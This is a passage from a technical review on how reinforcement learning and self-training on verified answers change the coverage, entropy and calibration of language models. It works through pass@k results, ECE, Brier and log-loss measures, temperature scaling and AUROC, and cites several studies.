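Coverage is also central to the dispute, mentioned in the previous section, over how much reinforcement learning does beyond sharpening. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a verifier supplies the reward, makes models better at finding solutions they could already reach but doesn't teach them new ones. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

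| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Single-sample accuracy nearly tripled, while coverage fell by five points. Yue and colleagues found similar patterns in other models and in coding and visual reasoning. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, the base model could solve 23 and the trained model could solve 19 of those 23. Some correct answers could have been lucky guesses, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. They found that each model had produced at least one sound solution to most of those problems.

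The fall in entropy explains only part of the lost coverage. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's. The trained model's coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. A higher temperature does not necessarily bring back the outputs that training removed.

However, three of the six reinforcement-learning algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared finished with a pass@256 slightly above the base model's 69.1%. In the run shown in the table, most of the loss in pass@256 came after step 150, when single-sample accuracy was rising only slowly.

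*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for this timing. Training often draws eight samples per problem. If one of them is right, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can't noticeably raise pass@256, but it still concentrates the model's outputs. In the paper's run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, single-sample accuracy on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

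Chen and colleagues argue that a fall in total coverage can hide gains. During ordinary training, the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems with no correct sample so far, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This is good evidence that RLVR does not have to reduce coverage.

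If the trained model solves a problem that the base model failed in 256 attempts, that does not prove it learned something entirely new. A base model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing all 256. Training may have made a rare solution more common, and no finite number of failures can rule this out.

According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), problems with rare but reachable solutions are most at risk. If a model answers a problem correctly 5% of the time, eight samples will include a correct answer only 34% of the time. Otherwise, training has no correct example to reinforce, while updates on other problems keep changing the model. The paper proposes keeping the model close to its original distribution on these problems and allowing sharpening where correct answers are already common.

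Making existing skills more reliable can also let a model solve new problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long solution is roughly the product of the chances of getting each step right. With 20 independent steps and a 70% success rate on each, a full solution is right about 0.08% of the time, and the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is right (pass@256) is 18%. If training raises the success rate per step to 90%, a full solution is right 12% of the time and pass@256 is close to 100%. In practice, the model can now solve a problem that it almost always failed before, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

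Part of the dispute is about what "sharpening" means. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a model with about a billion parameters through 13 training checkpoints on GSM8K. Single-sample accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They call this sharpening because the base model could already solve nearly all the problems, and because simple classifiers applied to the model's internal states got no better at detecting reasoning mistakes as training went on. Sharpening in the narrower sense used here would make rare right answers rarer. Training with a verifier can instead reinforce a rare right answer until it is common, and the rise in pass@256 suggests that this happened on at least some problems.

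A small drop in coverage may not show that a model lost diversity. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633 when Qwen3-14B went through RLVR, and concludes that the model had lost diversity. Those scores would match solving 20 and then 19 out of 30 problems, so the difference could be a single problem. The larger experiments are better evidence that long training runs reduce coverage, but they don't show that every RLVR run does.

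### Tasks with more than one right answer

The measures above assume that each question has one right answer. If someone asks a model to simulate a fair coin, both "heads" and "tails" are acceptable, but the model should give each half of the time. A model that answers "heads" 95% of the time has an entropy of 0.29 bits instead of the required 1 bit.

An ordinary calibration test would score the biased simulation as better than the fair one. Either answer counts as right, so accuracy is always 100%. The fair simulation puts 0.50 on its top answer and so appears underconfident by 0.50, while the biased one puts 0.95 on its top answer and appears underconfident by only 0.05. The right test for this task is to compare the model's distribution with the one the user asked for.

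In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked the base version and four further-trained versions of Llama-3.1, at both 8 and 70 billion parameters, for a random integer from 0 to 10. They collected 1,500 valid answers from each model. By a standard statistical measure, most of the further-trained models were about ten times as far from a uniform distribution as the base models, or more. Meta's further-trained version, Llama-Instruct, answered "7" most of the time. The base models also chose "7" more than any other number, but by a much smaller margin, so the training seems to have strengthened an existing preference.

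When West and Potts instead asked for ten random numbers in a row, all the models used the integers more evenly, and some of the larger further-trained models came closer to equal frequencies than the base model did. But the further-trained models tended to avoid repeating a number. The most common number of repeats was zero for every further-trained model, compared with three for the base models and for truly random sequences of this length.

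Outputs can lose entropy even when every answer remains equally frequent. Ten independent, uniform draws from 11 integers have 34.6 bits of entropy. A random sequence of ten that never repeats an integer has only 25.3 bits, even though every integer is equally likely at each position.

In some games, a predictable player loses more often. West and Potts had each model play hide and seek against an opponent that knew the model's probabilities and always searched its most likely hiding place. A model that chose uniformly would win about 86% of rounds. The larger base model won 75.5%, and the larger Llama-Instruct model won 31.0%. Llama-Instruct was trained partly on selected responses of its own, but its training also included other methods, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of self-training.

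Other tasks have several right answers but no required distribution. If a model is asked for a prime number below 10 and gives 2, 3, 5 and 7 equally often, its answers have 2 bits of entropy and are always right. Confidence measured by agreement among samples would be 0.25 for each answer, so it is more suitable here to ask the model whether each answer is correct, yes or no. If training makes the model always answer "7", it still serves a user who wants one prime, but a user who wants all four can no longer get them by sampling.

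People may want variety for its own sake in creative writing. West and Potts also held a small poetry contest in which human judges found the base models' poems the most original, though the further-trained models tended to write more pleasant ones.

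## Which measurements separate warranted confidence from overconfidence?

For questions with one right answer, the useful measurements all compare the model's probabilities with correct answers that the model did not supply. No single measurement is enough, because some don't detect a model that is overconfident in half of its answers and underconfident in the other half, and some depend almost as much on the size of the test as on the model.

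### The overconfidence gap

Let $c_i$ be the model's confidence in its top answer to question $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Over $N$ questions, the overconfidence gap is

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i).$$

The gap, mean confidence minus accuracy, is positive when the model is too confident on average and negative when it is too cautious. A calibrated model's gap averages zero over repeated tests, but chance can push it above or below zero on any one test. On 300 questions with an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about 0.03, so a gap of 0.04 would be weak evidence of overconfidence.

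The gap between average confidence and accuracy misses overconfidence and underconfidence that cancel out. If a model assigns 0.9 confidence to half of its answers and 0.5 to the other half, and 70% of the answers in each half are right, the gap is zero but the ECE is 0.20.

On multiple-choice questions, the gap between mean confidence and accuracy must be calculated from the model's top answers only. Over all four options, the gap is zero for any model, because the four probabilities add up to 1 and exactly one option is right, so mean confidence and the share of right options are both 0.25. Expected calibration error (ECE) can be calculated over all four options, as *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) does.

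### Expected calibration error and its noise

To calculate ECE, sort the answers by confidence into $M$ bins. If bin $m$ has $n_m$ answers with mean confidence $\bar c_m$, and a share $a_m$ of them are right, then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\bar c_m - a_m\bigr| .$$

The absolute value stops errors in different bins from cancelling, although errors within one bin still can. It also makes every chance difference count as error. Take a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences all lie close to 0.6, and test it on 300 questions in 10 bins. Each bin has 30 answers, of which 18 should be right, but the actual number will usually be a little higher or lower. The average size of the difference, as a share of the bin, is about

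$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times 0.4}{30}} \approx 0.07 .$$

Even a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.07 by chance. With 3,000 questions, it would be about 0.02. This casts some doubt on small differences in published results. Sumit and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.074 in their rescaled starting model, using 600 questions. With ten equal bins, chance alone could account for up to about 0.05 of that.

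Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, demonstrated the problem by simulating a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 answers and 15 equal-width bins each time. ECE was systematically well above zero. The bias also led to bad choices of recalibration method. When they chose among three methods for each of ten real image classifiers, the choice based on ECE matched the choice based on their best estimate of the true error in only three cases, compared with seven for a less biased version of ECE.

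In one study, estimates of expected calibration error (ECE) were less biased with bins that held equal numbers of answers than with bins of equal width. Using fewer bins reduces noise, but it can also push ECE below the true calibration error, because more overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out within each bin.

The size of the noise in ECE depends on accuracy, so comparing ECE before and after training can mislead. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) derives this for a version of ECE with squared differences, whose bias shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. The usual ECE behaves similarly. At a confidence of 0.95, a perfectly calibrated model tested on the same 300 questions would have an ECE of about 0.03. If self-training raised accuracy from 60% to 95% and the model was calibrated both times, its ECE would fall from 0.07 to 0.03, and a developer might wrongly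 report that calibration had improved.

A simple simulation randomly marks each answer right with a probability equal to its confidence, calculates ECE, and repeats this a thousand times. The average is the ECE that this set of confidences would produce under perfect calibration, and only an excess over it is evidence of miscalibration. *V-ECE* (2026) learns from one set of answers how to correct the model's confidence, then measures how much the correction helps on a separate set. A poor correction can only lower this estimate, so the method is more likely to understate miscalibration than overstate it.

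Even without noise, ECE does not measure whether confidence helps distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The starting model in the invented example has a perfect ECE of zero, although it gives every answer the same confidence.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2 .$$

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. It is a proper score, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected result by reporting the true probability. If 60% of a model's top answers are right, a confidence of 0.60 gives a score of 0.24, while an overconfident 0.95 gives a worse score of 0.3625.

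Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the score into three parts. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives the formula and a much shorter proof. Group the forecasts by their value $c_k$, let $a_k$ be how often the event happened in group $k$, and let $\bar a$ be how often it happened overall. Then

$$B = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k-\bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar a\,(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}} .$$

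Reliability measures miscalibration, so a lower value is better. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on how common the event is.

The event "the top answer is right" is a poor choice for comparing models, because training can change how often it happens. In the invented example, the right answer is equally likely to be listed first or second, so "the first-listed answer is right" happens half the time for every model. The table uses this event and assumes that a model's accuracy doesn't depend on the order of the answers.

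| Model | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (confidence 0.60, accuracy 60%) | 0.24 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| A (0.95, 60%) | 0.3625 | 0.1225 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| B (0.95, 95%) | 0.0475 | 0 | 0.2025 | 0.25 |
| C (0.95 on some answers and 0.50 on the rest, calibrated) | 0.205 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.25 |

Model A has the same resolution as the starting model, so its training added no information, and its score rose only because of a reliability penalty. Models B and C gain resolution and have no reliability penalty. If the event were "the top answer is right", the Brier scores would not change, but Model B's improvement would appear as a lower uncertainty term and its resolution would be zero. Someone who looked only at resolution would then conclude that Model B had learned nothing.

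Siegert also shows that the reliability term equals the improvement in score from recalibrating, which means replacing each confidence with the observed frequency. For Model A, replacing 0.95 with 0.60 brings the score back from 0.3625 to 0.24. Zhu and Ebert note that such statistical corrections can always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution. Anyone with enough questions with known answers can therefore correct Model A's overconfidence, but recalibration cannot give it Model B's resolution.

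The total Brier score is less informative than its parts because a gain in accuracy can outweigh a loss of calibration. A model with a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 80% has a Brier score of 0.18, better than the starting model's 0.24, but it is overconfident by 0.15. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the opposite when they compared the base version of Llama 3.1 (8B) with the instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow instructions in conversation. Accuracy on a multiple-choice exam rose from 62.8% to 69.1%, but the Brier score over all the options worsened from 0.171 to 0.201 because the loss of calibration outweighed the gain in accuracy.

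The split also has problems with real data. Confidences rarely repeat exactly, so they have to be binned, and Siegert notes that the three parts then no longer add up to the original score unless they are calculated as differences between scores. The observed frequencies are also noisy, and *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* finds that the split overstates how much recalibration could improve the score. It is safer to fit the recalibration on some questions and score it on others.

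### Comparing entropy with log loss

Log loss is the average surprise of the right answers, measured with the model's own probabilities:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 p_i(\text{right answer to question } i).$$

A calibrated model's expected log loss equals its entropy. Entropy is the average surprise we would see if right answers occurred as often as the model's probabilities imply, and log loss is the average surprise we actually see. The model is overconfident if its log loss is higher than its entropy and underconfident if it is lower.

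This is the most direct way to check whether a fall in entropy is warranted. Models A and B both have 0.29 bits of entropy. Model B's log loss is also 0.29 bits, but Model A's is

$$0.6\times 0.074 + 0.4\times 4.322 = 1.77 \text{ bits}.$$

The starting model's entropy and log loss were both 0.97 bits. As entropy fell, log loss fell in Model B and rose in Model A. Before training, Model D assigned a probability of 0.60 to answers that were right 80% of the time. Its log loss was lower than its entropy (0.85 versus 0.97 bits), so the test correctly identifies it as underconfident.

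In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) introduced the comparison between entropy and log loss for language models. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* shows how it follows from ordinary calibration if log loss replaces whether the top answer was right, and log loss must match entropy at every level of entropy. In practice, the paper checks only whether the two match on average, which is a weaker test because errors in opposite directions can cancel.

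They cancel less easily than in the overconfidence gap, though. For questions with two possible answers, a group with confidence $c$ and accuracy $a$ contributes

$$L - H = (c-a)\,\log_2\frac{c}{1-c} .$$

The last factor is 4.25 at a confidence of 0.95 but only 0.58 at 0.60, so overconfidence counts for much more in answers the model gives with high confidence. The earlier model, which was right on 80% of its 0.95 answers and 75% of its 0.60 answers, had an overconfidence gap of zero, but its log loss exceeded its entropy by 0.27 bits. The two can still match if one half of the answers is underconfident enough to offset the overconfidence in the other. For example, if confidence is 0.9 and accuracy is 80% in one half, and confidence is 0.7 and accuracy is 96% in the other, log loss and entropy are almost exactly equal.

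The values of entropy and log loss also matter, not just the difference between them. A model that puts 0.50 on both answers to every question has an entropy of 1 bit and a log loss of 1 bit, so it passes the test even though it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* compared four families of models with human-written encyclopedia articles, stories and code. The base models' entropy was above their log loss, and the difference grew as they wrote more. Sampling at a lower temperature reduced entropy and could make the two match, but it raised log loss. Instruction tuning had the same two effects and left the largest models with too little entropy. In the Llama 3 family, it seemed to increase the mismatch, but the researchers suspected a technical fault with those models. A smaller mismatch after training is therefore an improvement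 only if log loss hasn't risen.

Those results are about whole texts, where log loss also penalises a model for phrasing things differently from the human writer. To test confidence in answers, one should merge equivalent answers before calculating either quantity. Calculating log loss also requires an estimate of the right answer's probability, even when that probability is small. If ten samples all give the same wrong answer, the estimate is zero and log loss is infinite. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because one can read the probability of every option directly.

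### Fitting a temperature

If self-training sharpened every answer by the same amount, a single correction should undo it. To test for this, take questions with known answers that played no part in training and replace each answer probability $p_j$ with

$$\frac{p_j^{\,1/T}}{\sum_k p_k^{\,1/T}} .$$

Temperature scaling finds the temperature $T$ that gives the lowest log loss. A value above 1 flattens the probabilities and indicates overconfidence, while a value below 1 sharpens them and indicates underconfidence.

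The best temperature for Model A is 7.26, which lowers its confidence from 0.95 to 0.60. Its original confidence could have come from raising a 60/40 split to the power 7.26, which gives 95/5. The best temperature is 1 for Model B and 0.29 for Model D before training.

The temperature test and the comparison of log loss with entropy agree on the direction of the error when applied to the same answers. Temperature scaling raises every probability to the power $\alpha = 1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. At $\alpha = 1$, the slope of log loss with respect to $\alpha$ is $L - H$, where $L$ is log loss and $H$ is entropy. If log loss exceeds entropy, some power below 1 reduces log loss, so the best temperature is above 1. At the best temperature the slope is zero, so the log loss and entropy of the rescaled probabilities are equal. Braverman and colleagues proved a result of this kind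 for whole texts and showed that the correction also lowers log loss. They couldn't carry it out exactly because rescaling requires a sum over every possible text, but the sum is easy to compute for a short list of answers.

The temperature test also measures the error that remains after the correction. For the model with confidences of 0.95 and 0.60 whose errors cancelled in the overconfidence gap, the best temperature is about 1.9, which changes the two confidences to 0.83 and 0.55. ECE falls only from 0.15 to 0.11, because the correction pulled both confidences towards 0.50 and the lower one was already too low. Uniform sharpening of a calibrated model can't produce an error like this, so something else must have contributed. A temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the calibration of the fine-tuned models tested by Kadavath and colleagues, which showed that most of their overconfidence was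 uniform.

A fitted temperature above 1 after self-training doesn't show that the training caused the overconfidence. Sumit and colleagues used a model that was already far too confident before self-training, so its fitted temperature would have been above 1 then too. Isolating the effect of training requires fitting a temperature both before and after it and comparing the two.

### Discrimination

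Discrimination is about order. If a user has time to check only some of a model's answers, the wrong ones should have lower confidence than the right ones. The usual measure is AUROC, which compares a randomly chosen right answer with a randomly chosen wrong one:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}}).$$

A value of 1 means the model assigns higher confidence to every right answer than to any wrong one, while 0.5 is no better than chance.

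AUROC can't detect a general rise in confidence, because the ranking of answers by confidence stays the same. The starting model and Model A both score 0.5, since each gives every answer the same confidence. Model B also scores 0.5, although it is right 95% of the time. Model C scores 0.66.

In real models, too, the better calibrated of two confidence measures can be worse at discriminating between correct and incorrect answers. Meyer and colleagues tested two measures for DeepSeek Flash on their 99 trivia questions: a yes/no self-check and agreement with three further samples. Agreement looked better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.064 compared with 0.133 for the self-check. But the self-check had a higher AUROC, 0.920 compared with 0.765, so it would have been more useful for deciding which answers to check.

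Tied confidence scores matter after self-training because confidence often ends up close to 1. Suppose a model gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, all with a confidence of 1. The AUROC formula counts each tie as half, which gives 0.5. A program that sorts the answers by confidence and leaves tied ones in file order could return anything from 0 to 1, depending on where the wrong answers are in the file. Meyer and colleagues avoided a similar problem in a related measure by averaging over all possible orders of tied answers.

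Some ties come from how confidence is measured. Suppose a model gives its top answer 90% of the time on questions it knows well and 60% of the time on the others, and training raises these figures to 99.9% and 98%. Ten samples will then all agree on 99% of the questions it knows well and 82% of the others, so most comparisons end in a tie. AUROC falls even though the model's probabilities still rank the questions in the same order. Storing unrounded log probabilities preserves the difference.

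AUROC can also fall because a model has improved. If training corrects the mistakes the model was unsure of, accuracy rises, but only the confident mistakes remain, and these are harder to tell apart from right answers by their confidence.

### How the test itself can mislead

All these measures assume that the confidences and the correct answers are sound. Several common shortcuts make one or the other wrong.

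Using the same samples to choose a model's answer and measure its confidence can make the model look overconfident. If a model answers a two-way question by tossing a fair coin, its true confidence is 0.50. But ten samples split exactly five-five only about a quarter of the time, and the more common answer gets an average share of 62%, so the model appears overconfident by 0.12. With 100 samples, the average share is still 54%. Meyer and colleagues avoided this bias by picking the answer first and then counting how often it appeared in a fresh set of samples. The bias also makes any rise in confidence look smaller, because it almost disappears once a model gives one answer nearly every time.

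Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six instruction-tuned models with and without the chat template, the format that marks which parts of a conversation come from the user and which from the assistant. Adding the template raised average ECE from 0.193 to 0.220, with the weights unchanged. Comparing a base model given a plain prompt with a trained model given a chat prompt would therefore mix the effect of the template with the effect of training.

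The effect was much larger when a model rated an answer that appeared to be its own. Each model rated how likely each of the four options of an exam question was to be correct, with the option placed either in the assistant's part of the conversation or in the user's part. Confidence was higher when the option was in the assistant's part. The average difference across the six models was 15.8 percentage points for the yes/no self-check, 18.1 for a stated percentage and 26.8 for a scale in words from "very low" to "very high".

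On the verbal scale, this ownership bias was 2.5 points for Llama 3.1 (70B) but 46.1 for Qwen3 (30B). GPT-5.2 also showed it, with differences of 7.6 to 22.2 points. Only one of the four options can be right, so the confidence ratings should add up to 100%. When the answers were in the assistant's turn, they added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on how confidence was expressed. When the answers were in the user's turn, they added up to between 135% and 243%.

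Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend putting the model's answer in the user's turn before asking for confidence, which improved calibration in most of their tests. When comparing calibration before and after training, keeping the placement the same matters more. Testing both placements each time would be better still, because self-training could change the ownership bias.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change the confidence a model reports. Meyer and colleagues asked for confidence in the same answers using two prompts with the same meaning. Confidence moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. A change of 0.05 in a model's self-check is therefore not evidence about training if the prompt also changed.

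**Taking the labels from the model.** Sometimes a developer has no correct answers and uses the model's own majority answer as the label, so the model's top answer always counts as correct. The starting model then appears underconfident by 0.40, and Models A and B by 0.05. Model A's calibration appears to have improved greatly, but its overconfidence gap has actually grown from zero to 0.35. Labels from a closely related model are likely to cause a weaker form of the same problem, because related models often share mistakes.

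Even proper answer keys contain errors. The hand check by Meyer and colleagues raised DeepSeek Flash's measured accuracy from 86% to 90.9%, so bad labels alone would have added about five points to its overconfidence gap. Most of this error should cancel in a comparison before and after training, unless training changes how the model phrases its answers, since automatic matching may accept one phrasing and reject another.

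Calibration measured on the training questions can be misleading. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) defines calibration error separately for training examples and new ones, and only the error on new examples shows how well calibrated the model will be for users. If a verifier selected the training answers, the model may have memorised them, so it will be both confident and right on those questions and look better calibrated than it is. If nobody removed the mistakes, the model may instead look worse than it is, because it was trained on its own wrong answers to those questions.

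### Comparing a model before and after self-training

A sound comparison needs only one set of questions and two versions of the model:

1. Before training, set aside at least several hundred questions with correct answers from an outside source. Keep them and close copies of them out of the training data. Check by hand a sample of the answers that automatic matching marks as wrong.
2. Test both versions with the same prompt, chat format and sampling settings, and read confidence in the same way. If possible, use two ways of reading it.
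3. For each version, record top-answer accuracy, mean confidence in the top answer, answer entropy and log loss. Subtract the overconfidence gap before training from the gap after it.
4. Calculate ECE with equal numbers of answers in each bin, along with the ECE that noise alone would produce. Calculate the resolution and AUROC, counting ties as half.
5. Fit a temperature to each version on half of the questions and measure the remaining ECE on the other half.
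6. Estimate the uncertainty of each change with a paired bootstrap. Draw questions at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set, keep each question's results before and after training together, and recalculate the changes. Repeat this a thousand times or more and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Testing both versions of the model on the same questions makes the comparison more precise. Suppose there are 1,000 questions, each version answers 60% correctly, and 10% of the answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The standard error of the change in accuracy is about 0.010. It would be about 0.022 if each version answered a separate set of 1,000 questions.

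The number of wrong answers can limit a test's precision more than the number of questions does. In the study by Meyer and colleagues, each model made only eight or nine mistakes. When they averaged DeepSeek Flash's stated confidence with agreement among samples, the 95% range for the change in AUROC ran from −0.029 to +0.086, which is compatible with a small loss or a substantial gain. If the range for the change in the overconfidence gap is this wide, the test was too small.

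The table assumes that the changes are larger than chance would explain. Except where it states otherwise, the model was calibrated before training.

| Change in confidence and accuracy | Log loss and entropy after training | Other signs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rose by the same amount | Equal, and both lower than before | Best temperature stays near 1 | Warranted, as in Model B |
| Confidence rose, accuracy did not | Log loss above entropy | Best temperature above 1, AUROC about the same | Overconfident, as in Model A |
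| Neither average changed | Equal, and both lower than before | Resolution and AUROC rose | Warranted, as in Model C |
| Confidence rose to an accuracy that was already higher | Equal, and both lower than before | Best temperature rose from below 1 to about 1 | Warranted, as in Model D |
| Both rose, but confidence rose more | Log loss above entropy | Brier score may have improved | More accurate, but overconfident |
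| The averages still match, but ECE is well above its noise level | Equal or unequal | Much of the ECE remains after fitting a temperature | Overconfident in some answers and too cautious in others |
| Neither changed, and only the entropy of the text fell | Both unchanged for the merged answers | Resolution and AUROC unchanged | The wording became less varied, with no change in confidence |

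## Does confidence stay warranted when an outside check selects the training data?

Confidence usually stays warranted on the training questions, because the verifier keeps only correct answers and training on these raises confidence and accuracy together. On new questions, confidence can rise more than accuracy. The size of this gap depends on details such as how many verified answers each question contributes and exactly what the training rewards.

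### How filtering can make a model overconfident

The simplest method samples answers, discards the ones the verifier rejects and fine-tunes the model on the rest. If the model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, the answers the verifier accepts are all correct, so a model that fits them perfectly will answer it correctly every time, with full confidence. The same is true even if the model was right only 10% of the time, so filtering can replace a wrong top answer, which sharpening alone cannot do.

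Training a model only on its correct answers can make it overconfident on new questions. Suppose a model can't tell the questions in some large set apart. Each has two possible answers, A and B, and A is right for 60% of them. The model answers A 60% of the time, so it is calibrated. Suppose we then sample one answer to each question and keep only the correct ones. The model answers A and is right on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the questions, and it answers B and is right on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. A therefore makes up 36/52, or 69%, of the training answers. A model that fits this data will answer A to 69% of new questions of the same kind, although A is right for only 60% of them.

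If $c$ is the model's confidence in A and $a$ is the share of questions for which A is right, each round of filtering multiplies the odds of A by the same factor:

$$\frac{c_{\text{new}}}{1-c_{\text{new}}} = \frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

| Rounds of filtering | Confidence in A | Top-answer accuracy | Single-sample accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 60% | 52% |
| 1 | 0.69 | 60% | 54% |
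| 3 | 0.84 | 60% | 57% |
| 6 | 0.94 | 60% | 59% |

Although every answer in its training data was correct, after six rounds the model is almost identical to Model A from the earlier example, which was overconfident by 0.35. Real models can tell many questions apart, so they also learn something from the filtered data, and the usual result is probably a mixture of learning and unwarranted confidence.

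Keeping all correct samples biases the training data towards questions the model already solves often. Answers it already favours also pass the filter more often, because it gives them more often. With ten samples per question, 100 questions that the model solves 90% of the time would supply about 900 examples, while 100 questions that it solves 10% of the time would supply about 100. About 35 of the harder questions would supply none.

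Keeping one correct answer per question removes most of this bias. If the model samples until it gets each question right, A is the training answer for 60% of questions and B for 40%, and confidence stays at 0.60. In practice the number of samples is limited, so the hardest questions will still be missing from the training data.

Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers pushes the model more strongly in the same direction. The expected reward is the model's single-sample accuracy, which, as shown earlier, keeps rising as the model answers A more often. The best policy under this reward always answers A, so its samples all agree and 40% of its answers are wrong.

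Filtering also tends to lower entropy, for reasons that have little to do with calibration. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, derived an approximate rule for how rewarding a token changes entropy. Entropy falls if the token's surprise is below the entropy at that point in the text, and rises if the surprise is above it. Penalising a token has the opposite effects. With two possible answers, rewarding one with probability 0.6 lowers entropy, since its surprise is 0.74 bits and the entropy is 0.97. Rewarding one with probability 0.4 raises entropy at first. A model mostly samples tokens to which it assigns high probability, so rewarding correct outputs mostly lowers entropy. When Hao and colleagues trained only on correct outputs, entropy collapsed quickly, and when they trained only on incorrect ones, it stayed high.

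### Does confidence transfer further than accuracy?

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this question directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and rewarded only correct answers. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples a group of answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more probable. Then they asked the model to state its confidence, both on HotpotQA and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

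| Test questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 39.7% | 63.0% | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Six other sets (average) | 53.3% | 53.9% | 0.40 | 0.46 |

The trained model's scores match those of a model that states 100% confidence in every answer. Its ECE and Brier score both equal its share of wrong answers, 0.37 on HotpotQA and 0.46 on the other test sets, and its AUROC is 0.50. If nearly all of the original model's calibration error was overconfidence, its average stated confidence was already about 93% on both HotpotQA and the other sets. Training would then have raised confidence by about 7 percentage points on both, but accuracy by 23 points on HotpotQA and less than one point on the other sets.

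This is good evidence that confidence can transfer further than skill, but only for stated confidence. The model was never asked to state its confidence during training, or rewarded for doing so, so the shift to 100% was a side effect. Its token probabilities still helped somewhat to distinguish right answers from wrong ones after training. On HotpotQA, the average probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.72, although its ECE of 0.36 was almost as bad as that of the stated confidence.

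ECE can fall when accuracy rises a great deal, even if confidence becomes less informative. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks. Average accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. With confidence measured from token probabilities, ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248, but AUROC also fell, from 0.796 to 0.749. Both also fell for stated confidence, ECE from 0.435 to 0.372 and AUROC from 0.609 to 0.532. Ma and colleagues warn that ECE may fall trivially as accuracy improves, and their results support this.

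They also report that a version of ECE restricted to overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362. By their own formula this number can't be larger than ECE, but ECE after training was only 0.248, so they must have calculated the restricted version some other way. It is safer to rely on the AUROC.

### Three training methods on the same questions

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They started each time from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whose developers had already used GRPO. Four of their seven tasks required choosing a label or an option, and the other three required writing an answer: grade-school mathematics, trivia, and trivia with retrieved documents. Confidence was the probability of the chosen option in the first group and a yes/no self-check in the second. These are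 the averages over all seven tasks:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

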